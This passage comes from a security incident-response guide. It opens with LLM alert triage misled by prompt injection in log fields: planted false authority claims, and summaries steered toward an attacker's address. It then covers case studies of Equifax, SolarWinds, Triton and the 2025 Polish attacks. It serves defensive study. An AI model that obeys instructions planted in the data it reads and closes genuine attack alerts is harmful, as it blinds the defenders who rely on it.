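|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.4% |
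| One third | 60% | 9.1% |
| 68%, as with false authority and the simplest prompt | 29% | 15.1% |

Heartbeats and event counts would look normal in all three rows. A seeded test would also pass if the tester checked only the detector's log, or if the sample contained no misleading text. The tester can send each sample twice, once plain and once with a harmless false claim of authority in a field outsiders can write to. If only the plain copy reaches an analyst, the claim probably changed the verdict. Repeating the pair a few times helps rule out chance, since some models give different answers to the same input.

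A responder is nevertheless better off than with a muted endpoint agent, because the original alert and the records behind it should still exist.

### Signs in the triage records

An alert closed without cited evidence is one sign that text in the logs misled the model. Pandey and Bhujang advise requiring the model to name the fields that support any benign verdict. Responders can then search for closed alerts where the model named no fields, or only fields an outsider could have written. The verdict can still be wrong when the model cites real evidence. In Canale's tests, the models cited only events that were in the evidence but still closed alerts about real attacks.

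Summaries that omit important fields are another sign that text in the logs has misled the model. For each alert, software can list the fields that triggered the detector, such as the requested address, the account and the destination, and check whether the summary mentions them. A single omission means little, because short summaries leave things out for ordinary reasons, but repeated omission of the same field is a reason to check the raw record.

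The SOC should also look for a sudden rise in benign verdicts from one source. Suppose the model normally closes 60% of the alerts about a web server, but this week it closed 18 of 20. If the alerts were independent, it would close at least that many about 0.4% of the time. A SOC that watches 100 such sources would see this by chance roughly once every three weeks, and a new backup job could also cause it. The rise is a reason to read the 18 alerts, which takes an hour or two.

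Responders have to compare a run of benign verdicts with the tool's own history, because models differ so much in how often they flag harmless logs. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, found that models generally flag too much as malicious. On one set of harmless logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 blocks as malicious, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Ten benign verdicts in a row would therefore be routine from GPT-5 but very unusual from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

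### Working without the model's verdicts

When the SOC suspects that someone is misleading the model, it should withdraw the model's permission to close alerts or change systems. It should also save the prompts, the model's version and its answers, because asking the model again later may not reproduce a wrong verdict. Canale found that Gemini 4 could answer differently even on settings meant to prevent this.

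Fixed rules can handle some of the triage. The security company Elastic recommends using a database query for any check that a query can settle, because queries give the same answer each time and are not vulnerable to prompt injection. The queries should rely on fields that outsiders can't write. For example, a rule that closes every alert whose user agent names the defending organization's own scanner would be as easy to fool as the model.

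Other rules should send severe alerts to people regardless of the model's verdict. Canale tested a pipeline that sent analysts all alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more, along with certain rare, severe signals. The model could close the rest only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which closed none of them. In a second set of simulations it closed four of 23, so the rules limited the damage but did not eliminate it. The rules also did little for unfamiliar attacks, as the pipeline detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had excluded from tuning.

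If the SOC is too short-staffed to give up summaries, requesting them in a strict format may make an attack less likely to succeed. Nakajima (2026), in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, hid instructions in evidence that forensic tools collected. The attack succeeded in 0% to 12% of trials, depending on the model, when the request demanded a strict format with named fields, and in up to 100% when the request was looser. Pandey and Bhujang's fixed answers gave much weaker protection, so a SOC should test its own prompts before relying on a strict format.

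Narrowing a search to fewer logs can make a language model's summary easier to manipulate. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs on five small open models, in which a planted log entry was meant to make the summary direct staff to the attacker's email address. This worked in 60.4% of runs when the collection held ten logs, and in none when it held 50. Analysts under pressure tend to ask about a handful of suspicious records, which resembles the ten-log case.

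People therefore need to read the raw records for the most important alerts. The screen should mark which fields an outsider could have written. False explanations in the logs can fool people too, but people can check them. If a record mentions an approved repair, the analyst can look up the ticket and phone the team concerned, using a number from the staff directory rather than the log.

### Reviewing the closed alerts

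The SOC should then review every alert the model dismissed in the suspect period, which might start at the first suspicious login or the first misleading text in the raw logs. Searching for full sentences in fields that normally hold short codes can find clumsy attempts, but a plausible false explanation can look like an ordinary log entry. If there is no better start date, the review has to go back to when the model first had permission to close alerts. Sending the old alerts to the same model, or to another model with the text still in them, would expose the review to the same misleading text.

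Suppose a company receives 400 alerts a day and the model closes 340 of them. Over a suspect period of 14 days, that makes 4,760 closed alerts. Fixed queries on trustworthy fields explain 60% of these, which leaves 1,904. An analyst needs four minutes for each, and four analysts have six working hours a day for alerts.

| Work | Alerts | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent group: machines under suspicion, unfinished analyses, closures that rest on outsiders' text | 240 | 16 |
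| The rest | 1,664 | 111 |
| Whole review | 1,904 | 127 |

The analysts work a total of 24 hours a day, but they must also handle new alerts, because the model no longer closes any. The same queries explain 204 of the 400 alerts that arrive each day, and the other 196 take the analysts 13 hours. That leaves 11 hours a day for the review, so the urgent group takes about a day and a half and the whole review takes nearly 12 days, compared with just over five if the analysts did nothing else. A company that expects to need such a review should arrange extra analysts in advance.

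Sampling the rest saves time but cannot rule out an attack. If analysts read 300 randomly chosen alerts from the 1,664 and find no attack, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group are attack alerts. That still allows for around 16, and one may be enough to reveal an intrusion. The sample takes 20 hours to read and is best used to decide how urgently to read the remainder. If it contains even one attack alert, the analysts should next read every closed alert that shares that alert's source, account or cover story.

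## Equifax 2017 and FireEye 2020: breaches found without an alert

At Equifax and FireEye, people discovered serious intrusions while their intrusion detectors were reporting nothing, although neither breach depended on a compromised machine-learning model. An administrator at Equifax, a US credit reporting company, was making routine equipment checks, and an analyst at FireEye, a US security company, was looking into a newly registered phone.

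### Equifax: an inspection device with nothing to inspect

*Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), relies largely on Equifax's own documents and officials for its account of the breach. In March 2017, a US government team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, software for building web applications. Equifax passed the warning on, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have installed the fix never received it. A scan a week later missed the flaw on the company's dispute portal, a website where consumers contest errors in their credit reports.

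Attackers began taking data through the portal on 13 May. They found a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move from the portal's three databases to 48 others. They ran about 9,000 queries and sent the results out in small amounts over encrypted web connections. The attack lasted about 76 days and exposed the records of at least 145.5 million people in the United States.

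Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack. It needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic token that proves a system's identity, to read encrypted traffic. The certificate had expired, so the device let encrypted traffic through unread. On 29 July, the administrator found the fault, renewed the certificate and, once inspection resumed, saw system commands running in ways that were not normal. Equifax blocked several internet addresses, and took the portal offline the next day when the suspicious activity continued.

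Official accounts differ on how long the certificate had been expired. GAO puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months without renewal. Part of the nine-month difference may come from counting to different dates, but the start of the breach on 13 May and the renewal on 29 July are only about two and a half months apart. The two figures might also refer to different certificates, since the committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 expire, including 79 used to monitor important domains.

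GAO got its figure from Equifax officials. The committee's Republican staff reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees, but Equifax said their report contained significant inaccuracies, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). On either figure, the device could not read encrypted traffic throughout the attack, so a lack of alerts about that traffic did not indicate whether it was malicious.

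The device was switched on and passing traffic, so it would have passed a basic heartbeat check. A better measure is the share of encrypted connections that the device decrypted and inspected, which would have been zero. A list of certificates and their expiry dates would have given even earlier warning, and takes little work to maintain.

An unexplained fall in alerts can be a sign of a fault, as it can with a poisoned detector, but a team may miss the fault if it takes the fall as good news. If a working device averages three independent false alarms a week on encrypted traffic, it would go two weeks without any only about 0.25% of the time.

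The fault was easy to overlook because the device was designed to "fail open", meaning that it let traffic through when it could not do its job. If it had blocked the traffic instead, customers would have lost access to the portal, and someone would probably have renewed the certificate within hours. But blocking causes an outage each time a certificate lapses, and in a plant it could cut operators off from their equipment. A sensible compromise is to let the traffic through and send an urgent fault report to someone who has to respond to it.

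The databases held evidence that did not depend on the device. The attackers ran 9,000 queries, an average of about 118 a day, which GAO notes was far more than normal operations would need. Nothing limited how often an account could query the data. A daily count from the databases' own logs might have exposed the attack in May or June if someone had known the usual number and looked.

### FireEye: a second phone

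FireEye's staff needed a one-time code from a registered phone to log in to the company's network from outside. Whenever someone registered a new phone, the system sent the security team a routine notice. The notice recorded a change to an account, which no intrusion detector had flagged as an attack.

According to *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (Zetter, 2023), one such notice reached Henna Parviz, an analyst at FireEye's Mandiant division, on 10 November 2020. The new phone was a Samsung with no phone number. Its user had logged in from an address in Florida, where the employee did not live, while the employee was logged in from home with an older iPhone.

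FireEye's chief executive, Mandia (2021), told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that such registrations are common when popular new phones come out. The team followed up anyway. Security Management's *Spies in the Supply Chain* reports that the team asked the employee whether he had registered another device, and he said no. *FireEye Breach Discovery* (2021), a blog post based on press reports, adds that the system had notified both the employee and the security team. Mandia dates the discovery to late November, about two weeks later than Zetter does.

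The team blocked the phone and spent a day investigating. It found that the intruders had hijacked the system that checks employees' identities, so they could take over accounts or create new ones. Zetter reports that about ten investigators then started work in secret, and that nobody told their managers why. They found that the intruders had mostly used administration tools already on the network, which helps explain why nothing had raised the alarm earlier. Mandia took the matter to the National Security Agency just before Thanksgiving, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). More than 100 employees eventually joined the investigation.

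When FireEye announced the breach on 8 December, it still did not know how the intruders had got in. The investigators had tested and rejected many theories before they found a clue in old traffic logs. Months earlier, one of the company's servers had briefly contacted an unknown system on the internet. The server ran Orion, network management software from the Texas company SolarWinds, and should have contacted only SolarWinds.

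Orion consisted of more than 18,000 files. Three investigators took about a day to find the one responsible, a file that performed one malicious action among more than 4,000 legitimate ones. The file carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so the two main possibilities were that someone had planted a forged file on FireEye's server or that SolarWinds itself was distributing the malicious code. An investigator downloaded an Orion update from SolarWinds' website and found the same code in it.

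FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and the next day published ways to detect the malware. It then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a feature that stopped the malware from running. Mandia acknowledged that this did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a victim's network.

The intruders had compromised 71 SolarWinds email accounts, probably to learn whether anyone had noticed them. So for the first few days, SolarWinds staff communicated by phone and through outside accounts. These are out-of-band channels, meaning they do not pass through the network under suspicion.

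### Why the phone was cheap to check

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Almost all newly registered phones are harmless, but the second phone looks suspicious to anyone who knows about SolarWinds. A fair test of the analyst's decision is whether checking such registrations would be worthwhile if most checks found nothing.

Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, each of whom registers a new phone every three years. That makes 1,000 registrations a year, and asking about all of them takes 83 hours at five minutes each. If one registration in 5,000 is an intruder's, the company will find one intrusion every five years for about 417 hours of work. That is little work to find an intrusion as serious as FireEye's.

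Each answer also changes the odds greatly. The table uses invented rates and assumes that an intruder's phone always produces the evidence shown, and that the two pieces of evidence are independent for harmless registrations.

| Evidence | How often a harmless registration produces it | Chance that an intruder registered the phone |
|---|---|---|
| A new phone | Always | 0.02% |
| The employee denies registering it | 1 in 1,000 | 16.7% |
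| The two phones are also in use in different states at once | 1 in 100 | 95.2% |

On its own, the employee's denial could be an honest mistake, for example if the IT department had registered the phone for them. Together with the login records, it is very strong evidence.

The check was easy mainly because one known person could answer the question. Acting on the answer carried little risk, since blocking a genuine phone by mistake would only inconvenience one employee. Few odd events are this easy to settle. An unfamiliar process on a server may have no obvious owner, and stopping a pump to see what happens could be dangerous.

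The question has to reach the employee by a route the intruder does not control. FireEye's intruders could take over accounts, so they might have been able to answer an email in the employee's name. A phone call is safer, as long as nobody has recently changed the number in the staff directory.

Asking about every phone registration takes more work than following a rule drawn from this case, such as checking only phones without a number, but it depends less on what one intruder did. The analyst noticed the missing number only after opening the record, and another intruder could easily supply one.

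Other organisations had also investigated suspicious activity but did not find the backdoor. Zetter reports that the US Justice Department found suspicious traffic from a server running Orion in late May 2020. Its team contacted SolarWinds and mentioned a particular file, but SolarWinds' engineers found no flaw. Around the same time, the security company Volexity was removing intruders from a think tank for the third time. It traced them to an Orion server, could not find a backdoor and disconnected the server from the internet. The campaign stayed hidden for about six more months.

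These investigators were not careless. FireEye had specialists who could take the whole Orion product apart, and it kept looking after the obvious explanations had failed. When an inquiry ends without an explanation, responders should record the case as unexplained and keep the evidence. If they close it as harmless, nobody is likely to connect it with the next odd event. Volexity also took a reasonable precaution by disconnecting the server, which limited the harm without anyone needing to know the cause.

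### Hearing about it from someone else

Most SolarWinds victims learned of the intrusion from someone else. Mandia testified that dozens of organisations did not know they had been breached until law enforcement or a business partner, such as FireEye or Microsoft, told them. Some customers had received the malicious update in March, about eight months before FireEye's discovery. At the think tank, Volexity found an older backdoor that the intruders had planted three years before using it.

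Such long stays are typical of only some kinds of attack. Spies want to remain unnoticed, but ransomware criminals such as the Gentlemen's affiliates often reveal their presence within days by encrypting files.

Outsiders can learn of an intrusion first because they see several victims at once. In this campaign, the attackers gave each victim a separate control server, with a name that partly imitated a machine on the victim's own network. Each name looked ordinary to its victim, but two Microsoft investigators who saw a list of the names could work out who the victims were. One was FireEye, where a colleague had asked for their help without saying that the company had been breached.

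An outside warning of this kind is an independent check on the victim's detector. An organisation can prepare for one by publishing a security contact and making sure someone reads the messages. Whoever takes the call should not dismiss it just because the detector shows no alerts. They should ask for details the organisation can verify, such as times, addresses and file names, and ring back on a publicly listed number, since an attacker could pose as a helpful outsider.

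Outside warnings often come late. Mandia complained that victims may learn of a theft long after it happens, partly because companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity if they share what they know. He proposed confidential reporting with legal protection for those who report. His company would benefit from that protection, but his account of the delay fits the SolarWinds case. An organisation that is the only target of an attack may never receive an outside warning.

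### Decoy accounts and files

A decoy is an account, file or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The owner places it where an intruder is likely to look and sets an alarm for any use of it, so the alarm works without a model of normal activity.

| Decoy | What sets off the alarm | Harmless causes | How an intruder may avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with an attractive name, such as a backup administrator | Any attempt to log in | Security scans, password audits, mistyped names | Notice that the account has no history of use |
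| File that appears to hold passwords or plans | Someone opens or copies it | Backups, search indexing, antivirus scans, curious staff | Take only files known to be valuable |
| False password stored among real ones | Any attempt to use it | Administrators testing old passwords | Use only passwords seen in current use |

False alarms are usually few and easy to explain, because the same backup program tends to open the same decoy file every night. The owner can exclude that program, but an intruder who takes it over can then read the file without setting off the alarm. Decoy accounts tend to cause fewer false alarms than decoy files, since fewer automatic programs try to log in to them.

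An alarm from a decoy is much more informative than the lack of one. Suppose a set of decoys catches half of all intruders within a week and gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet weeks. If the chance of an attack is 20% beforehand, an alarm raises it to 92.6%. A week without an alarm lowers it only to 11.2%, because many intruders never touch a decoy.

A decoy is an independent check only if its alarm does not pass through the systems under suspicion. If an endpoint agent watches the decoy file, an intruder who stops the agent also disables the decoy. If the alarm for a decoy account depends on the domain controller's log, an intruder who controls that server can stop the alarm or delete the record. The machine that checks the login should therefore report each attempt directly to a separate system with its own administrators. The owner should also test the decoys regularly and keep the list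 of decoys off the main network.

How well decoys work depends on how the intruder searches. The Equifax attackers looked through many databases and used passwords they had found in a shared store. A false password in that store would have had a good chance of exposing them, whether or not the inspection device was working. But Mandia said that FireEye's intruders went after specific information and people and did not appear to search at random, so they might well have ignored a decoy file.

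## Petro Rabigh 2017: normal displays and unexplained safety shutdowns

Intruders at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, got into the equipment meant to prevent explosions and gas releases. Twice in the summer of 2017, that equipment shut down part of the complex for no reason that staff could see. They treated the first shutdown as an equipment fault, and the intruders stayed in the network for another two months.

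Researchers call the malware Triton, after the Triconex safety controllers it attacked. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* summarises the US indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that Triton was designed to let the targeted refinery run unsafely while appearing normal, an aim similar to Stuxnet's. The indictment does not name the refinery, but Hart Energy says earlier reports identified it as Petro Rabigh.

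### A separate system for emergencies

A safety instrumented system brings a plant to a safe state when the process exceeds its limits. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* lists the system's parts as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements. The logic solvers are controllers that determine whether action is needed, and the final elements, such as valves, carry it out. Petro Rabigh's Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, protected burners and a unit that handled hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous and flammable gas. They could stop the process without an operator's approval.

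The ordinary control system keeps the process running. Engineers try to give the safety system its own sensors, controllers and network, so that a fault or an intruder in one system leaves the other working. A simple formula shows what the separation is worth:

dangerous events per year = demands per year × chance that the safety system fails when needed

A demand occurs when the process exceeds a limit and the safety system has to act. If demands occur once in ten years and the safety system fails one time in 100, a dangerous event occurs about once in 1,000 years. If an intruder has disabled the safety system, one occurs every ten years. An intruder who also controls the ordinary system can create the demand, so the plant's accident record can no longer be used to estimate the risk.

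At Petro Rabigh, one engineering workstation belonged to the ordinary control system and was also connected to the safety controllers, so anyone who took it over could reach both.

### 2 June: a shutdown without a security investigation

Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes how prosecutors allege the attack unfolded. The intruders entered the office network in May. They used stolen credentials to move through a server that stored historical plant data and reach the engineering workstation, where they installed a backdoor. Software could load new code onto a safety controller only when the controller's physical key was in the "program" position, and staff had left some keys there. The intruders loaded an early version of Triton onto one controller, which detected a fault and started an emergency shutdown within minutes.

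Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports conflicting accounts of the inquiry into the June shutdown. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the second shutdown, said that Schneider had collected the controller's logs, checked its mechanics and attributed the June shutdown to a mechanical failure. Schneider said that it had not been on site in June, and that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, which found no fault and returned them.

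Schneider also said that disconnecting the processors had cleared their memory. Triton ran only in memory, so this would have destroyed the most direct evidence of it. The engineering workstation might still have held evidence, but nobody looked there for an intruder. According to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), the June inquiry covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity.

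If Schneider's account is right, the laboratory had shown that the processors worked but had not explained why one of them stopped the plant. The inquiry should have stayed open after this finding of no fault, but the plant restarted after about a week.

### 4 August: six controllers and a normal control room

The second shutdown came on a Friday evening, during the Saudi weekend, when few staff were on site. Six safety controllers tripped. According to E&E News, control-room engineers noticed nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

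The attackers probably caused the shutdown by mistake. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that FireEye, which the plant later hired, reached this conclusion with moderate confidence. The controllers' redundant processors check each other's code, and the controllers stopped the process when that check failed. A version of Triton that passed this check might have stayed hidden until an emergency.

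Staff found that someone had sent unauthorised changes to the controllers from a computer with a remote session open. Even so, the first person to call Gutmanis, then at a large Saudi oil and gas organisation, described "mechanical issues". Gutmanis told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that the caller mentioned only the August shutdown. When he heard about odd logins on a Friday night, he asked to fly to the plant.

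His team first used Schneider's engineering software to compare the program on each controller with the stored copy, and found differences in the inputs and outputs. They then examined the engineering workstations, where Naser Aldossary, another responder, found a folder named "HP" that contained part of the Python programming language. An engineer told him the plant had no HP printers. The team also found Triton's files, one of which imitated a genuine Triconex program. They copied the machine's disk and memory. When they looked again, someone had deleted the files.

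Firewalls between the office and plant networks had recorded successful and failed connections. The team matched the times of these connections with the creation times of files on the workstation, and so traced the intruder back to the company's VPN. These records did not depend on the safety controllers or the operators' screens.

The public accounts disagree on several dates and durations:

| Event | One account | Another account |
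|---|---|---|
| First shutdown | 2 June, which was a Friday | A Saturday, according to Gutmanis and E&E News |
| First outage | Seven days | About a week |
| Second shutdown | 4 August | 7 August, in Dark Reading's 2019 article |
| What happened at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August | The controllers tripped | The intruders installed a new version of Triton, hours before the trip |
| Second outage | Ten days | About a week, according to Gutmanis |

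The first column of accounts follows Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which also contains both versions of what happened at 7:43 p.m. The *Case Study* gives a ten-day outage ending on 14 August, when news of the restart appeared. Gutmanis said each affected plant on the site was down for at least a week, so some units may have restarted earlier than others. The conflict over 7:43 p.m. matters more to a responder, because the two versions differ on whether staff had several hours that evening to notice the new malware.

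### The Idaho count of 46 signs

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, reviewed public reports of the attack and identified 46 signs that staff could have noticed. It counted 41 before the August shutdown and judged 14 of these easy to notice.

The totals need small corrections. The laboratory's own appendix lists 42 signs before the shutdown. The 14 easy ones include traffic from the password-stealing tool Mimikatz twice, so only 13 are distinct. One of those 13 is malicious code in the controllers' memory, which was not easy to see. Gutmanis told Rhysider that responders could not copy programs back off these controllers, and an infected one still behaved normally when engineers used it.

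The laboratory also named the groups of staff who might have seen each sign. No single group could have seen all of them.

| Sign | Staff who could have seen it | Why they might have overlooked it |
|---|---|---|
| Mimikatz traffic | IT staff, IT and OT security | Security testers use the same tool |
| Unusual VPN logins | IT staff, IT and OT security | Contractors log in at odd hours |
| Remote sessions on the safety workstation | IT staff, IT and OT security | Administrators use the same software |
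| Files imitating Triconex software | IT and OT security | The names looked right |
| Traffic to safety controllers outside working hours | Engineers, IT and OT security | Engineers may be doing maintenance |
| Controllers left in program mode | Operators, engineers, IT and OT security | It had become routine |
| Emergency shutdown | Operators and engineers | Equipment does fail |

Idaho National Laboratory's *Methodology for Cybersecurity in Operational Technology Environments* (2021) describes how staff can decide whether to respond to an attack or repair a fault. In the first stage, perception, someone notices an anomaly and judges that it deserves investigation. In the next, comprehension, staff ask who else needs to know, collect records from other departments and look for related anomalies until they are confident enough to decide.

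In the second stage, a statistical model updates the probability of an attack method as evidence arrives. In the laboratory's example of the misuse of valid accounts, one observation raises the probability to 48%, and two more raise it only to 51%. A record that staff then collect, such as a login entry, raises it to 95%, and a second record raises it to 99%. Collecting one good record can be more useful than waiting for more anomalies. The model's probabilities come from expert judgement, so the 95% is not a measured success rate.

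One weakness of the method is that staff treat an event as a maintenance problem if they don't find enough evidence of an attack. After the June shutdown, the processors' memory was empty and nobody had searched the workstation, so staff could have followed this rule and restarted the plant without completing the inquiry. After a safety trip, the case should instead stay open until staff find an ordinary cause that accounts for it.

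Later tools are meant to make the method easier to use. *Operational Process for Trigger Identification and Comprehension (OPTIC)* (Honas, 2024) presents an application that guides staff in judging whether an anomaly is malicious. Maccarone, Valme and Anaya (2025) describe another that combines observations from different people, which would suit a case where the signs were spread over several departments.

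### Could staff have understood the attack within ten days?

Idaho National Laboratory claims that responding to the attack and understanding it could have taken under ten days if staff had identified the signs earlier. The laboratory does not show how it reached that figure or say when the ten days begin. It says the attack was fully understood in November, about 90 days after the second shutdown, when the security company Dragos published an analysis of Triton. But its reference for that analysis gives the date as 14 December, 132 days after the shutdown.

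Staff at the plant could act once they had good evidence that an intruder had reached the safety controllers. They did not need a full analysis of the malware, so neither date is the right comparison for the plant. Gutmanis's team had that evidence within weeks of the August shutdown.

A ten-day inquiry that began on 2 June would have finished on 12 June, 53 days before the second shutdown. There was probably something to find, because the backdoor had been on the workstation since 29 May and the intruders had just used that computer to load Triton. But the August team had six affected controllers, an exact time to search around and attack files that the intruders had carelessly left behind. An inquiry that examined the workstation in June could plausibly have taken ten days, but this is unproven because nobody has published what the computer held then.

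The idea that staff should have recognised the attack from the earlier signs is more open to the charge of hindsight. Idaho National Laboratory compiled its list of signs from the work of investigators who already knew there had been an attack, and it did not measure how often each sign appears for harmless reasons. If each of the 13 distinct easy signs appeared harmlessly once a fortnight, staff would have 338 cases a year to check, which would take 1,352 hours at four hours each. The laboratory accepts that recognising an attack is much harder in real life than in hindsight.

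Unexplained safety trips, by contrast, are rare. A plant might have one or two a year, and after each one staff would need to look for the same signs on only a few machines, over a few days. Staff could see that this is worth doing without knowing about Triton.

Two of the earlier signs had also raised alarms. The company's antivirus software flagged the Mimikatz traffic, according to Dark Reading, though the date of that alert is not public. Operators also saw alarms showing that controllers were in program mode, and cleared them once a day. In both cases, staff had a warning and did not act on it, and a better detector would not have changed that.

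### Running a plant whose safety system is in doubt

Managers had already decided to restart the plant by the time Gutmanis's team arrived. He told Rhysider that they considered a longer stoppage extremely expensive, and that managers would hesitate to shut a plant down even after a report that an advanced intruder was inside it. His team therefore worked in a running plant whose safety controllers they did not trust. Aldossary remembered stepping outside and wondering whether the air was safe to breathe.

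It is hard to say what a few more days would have cost. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the ten-day August outage cost about $938,000 in revenue. That looks far too low for a company with annual sales of over $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, even if only part of the complex stopped.

Safety was also a reason to be cautious about stopping the plant, because shutting down and restarting a refinery are both hazardous. The responders also feared that the intruders had left code that would act when their connection was lost, which could have made it dangerous to cut the network while the plant was running.

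A manager who used the earlier formula might underestimate the risk of keeping the plant running, because the formula covers only accidental demands. With one demand in ten years and no working safety system, the chance of a dangerous event in any ten days is 0.1 × 10 ÷ 365, or about 0.27%, which may seem tolerable for a short period. However, E&E News reports that investigators believed the intruders had also reached the ordinary control system, so the intruders might have been able to cause a demand at a time they chose.

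*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes how a plant might operate while it restores its safety system. The plant can rely on protection that intruders cannot reprogram, such as pressure relief valves, barriers around hazardous material and safety logic built from electrical relays. People following a written procedure can also watch the process and trigger an emergency shutdown by hand.

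This works only if the gauges and switch those people use do not depend on the suspect controllers, and if the process becomes dangerous slowly enough for them to act. A person can watch a tank that takes an hour to overfill, but may be too slow when a burner goes out and gas keeps flowing. Managers should therefore decide unit by unit. Where no other protection can act in time, the unit should stay down until the safety system is working again. If the unit is already running, the people responsible for process safety should plan how to stop it, because an improvised shutdown adds danger.

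### A joint inquiry before restart

Process, safety and security staff should investigate an unexplained safety trip together before the plant restarts. Process engineers can establish whether any real condition, such as high pressure, should have caused the trip. Safety engineers can establish which controller triggered it and whether that controller's program has changed. Security staff can find out who connected to the engineering workstation beforehand. At Petro Rabigh in June, the process and safety questions had no satisfactory answer, and nobody asked who had connected to the workstation.

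The inquiry can end quickly if the evidence supports an ordinary cause, such as a failed sensor that trips the system again on a test bench. A part that passes every test is not a good explanation for the shutdown. Blaming a person too readily can end an inquiry too soon. In 2025, staff at a Polish heat plant at first mistook an attack for a contractor's error.

Repairs destroy evidence, so before anyone removes power from a controller, the team should download its diagnostic logs and copy the workstation's disk and memory. Downloading the logs took Gutmanis's team five to ten minutes per attempt. If the process is not yet in a safe state, the team should make it safe first.

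Everyone involved also needs the full history. The person who first called Gutmanis didn't mention the June shutdown, which would have made a mechanical explanation for the August shutdown much less convincing. Later, at the plant's request, Schneider reported its findings only to FireEye, and Gutmanis complained that his team received none of them. One named person should keep a shared timeline that includes earlier shutdowns and the supplier's findings.

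The team should keep that timeline off the suspect network. When Petro Rabigh introduced login codes sent by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists and intercepted the codes, according to E&E News. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that after the August attack the intruders broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

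### Checking the safety system itself

The attackers at Petro Rabigh targeted the safety system, so responders who doubt a detector or a control-room display can't assume that the safety system will stop the plant if they are wrong. The team has to verify that system before relying on it, and no single check is enough.

Comparing the controller's program with the stored copy, as Gutmanis's team did, can reveal changes. But an intruder who controls the workstation may have altered the stored copy or the comparison software, so responders should use a clean computer and a copy of the program from before the intrusion. Even then, the comparison may not cover the firmware, the controller's built-in software. Triton changed the firmware in memory and disabled the check that should have detected the change.

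In a functional test, which covers more of the system, engineers simulate a dangerous reading and confirm that the right valve closes. This shows that the safety function works now, but an infected controller could still pass because Triton was designed to lie dormant until it received a particular network message.

Restarting the controller would remove Triton from memory. The team should restart it only once the process is in a safe state and they have saved the evidence. They should then reload trusted firmware and the approved program, and repeat the functional tests. Once Triton was installed, the intruders could use it whatever the key's position, so turning the key out of program mode is not a substitute for restarting. If the intruders still control the workstation and a key is still in program mode, they can load Triton again.

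The FBI therefore recommends a separate network for the safety system, workstations that connect to nothing else, and regular checks of the keys. It also recommends an alarm for program mode. Petro Rabigh already had one, so the plant also needs a rule that the alarm stays open until someone has walked to the controller and turned the key out of program mode, or recorded who needs it there and for how long. The walk from the control room takes ten minutes, according to Rhysider.

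## Poland 2025: a heat plant attack first taken for a contractor's mistake

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and heat homes. Staff at the smaller plant initially blamed a contractor's mistake, much as staff at Petro Rabigh had blamed faulty equipment for the first shutdown there.

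Most of the evidence comes from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, covers the larger plant and the farms. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, covers the smaller plant.

| Site | What the attackers did | Effect on the service | How staff learned of a problem |
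|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant, nearly 500,000 customers | Ran software that destroys data on the plant's computers | No reported loss of heat or electricity | The endpoint detector blocked the software |
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Damaged the devices that connect each farm to its grid operator | Generation continued | Grid operators lost communication |
| Smaller plant, 50,000 residents | Stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water-treatment system | A short outage inside the plant, with no loss of heat or electricity to customers | The turbine stopped |

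### The large plant: a detector that worked

The attackers at the large plant used a wiper, malware that destroys data without demanding a ransom. They had administrator rights over the Windows network and used its central policy system to run the wiper on many computers. The antivirus software did not detect the wiper, but the endpoint detector halted it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The detector used canary files, decoys that set off an alarm when a program starts to change them.

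The attackers then rebuilt the wiper and tried again. ESET, which makes the detector, counted three versions that day and believes its product interfered with all of them. The last two were built 53 minutes apart, if the attackers did not forge the build times. IOActive's *Lessons from the Polish Energy Sector Incident* (2026) points out that canary files work without prior knowledge of the malware, because they react to the overwriting itself.

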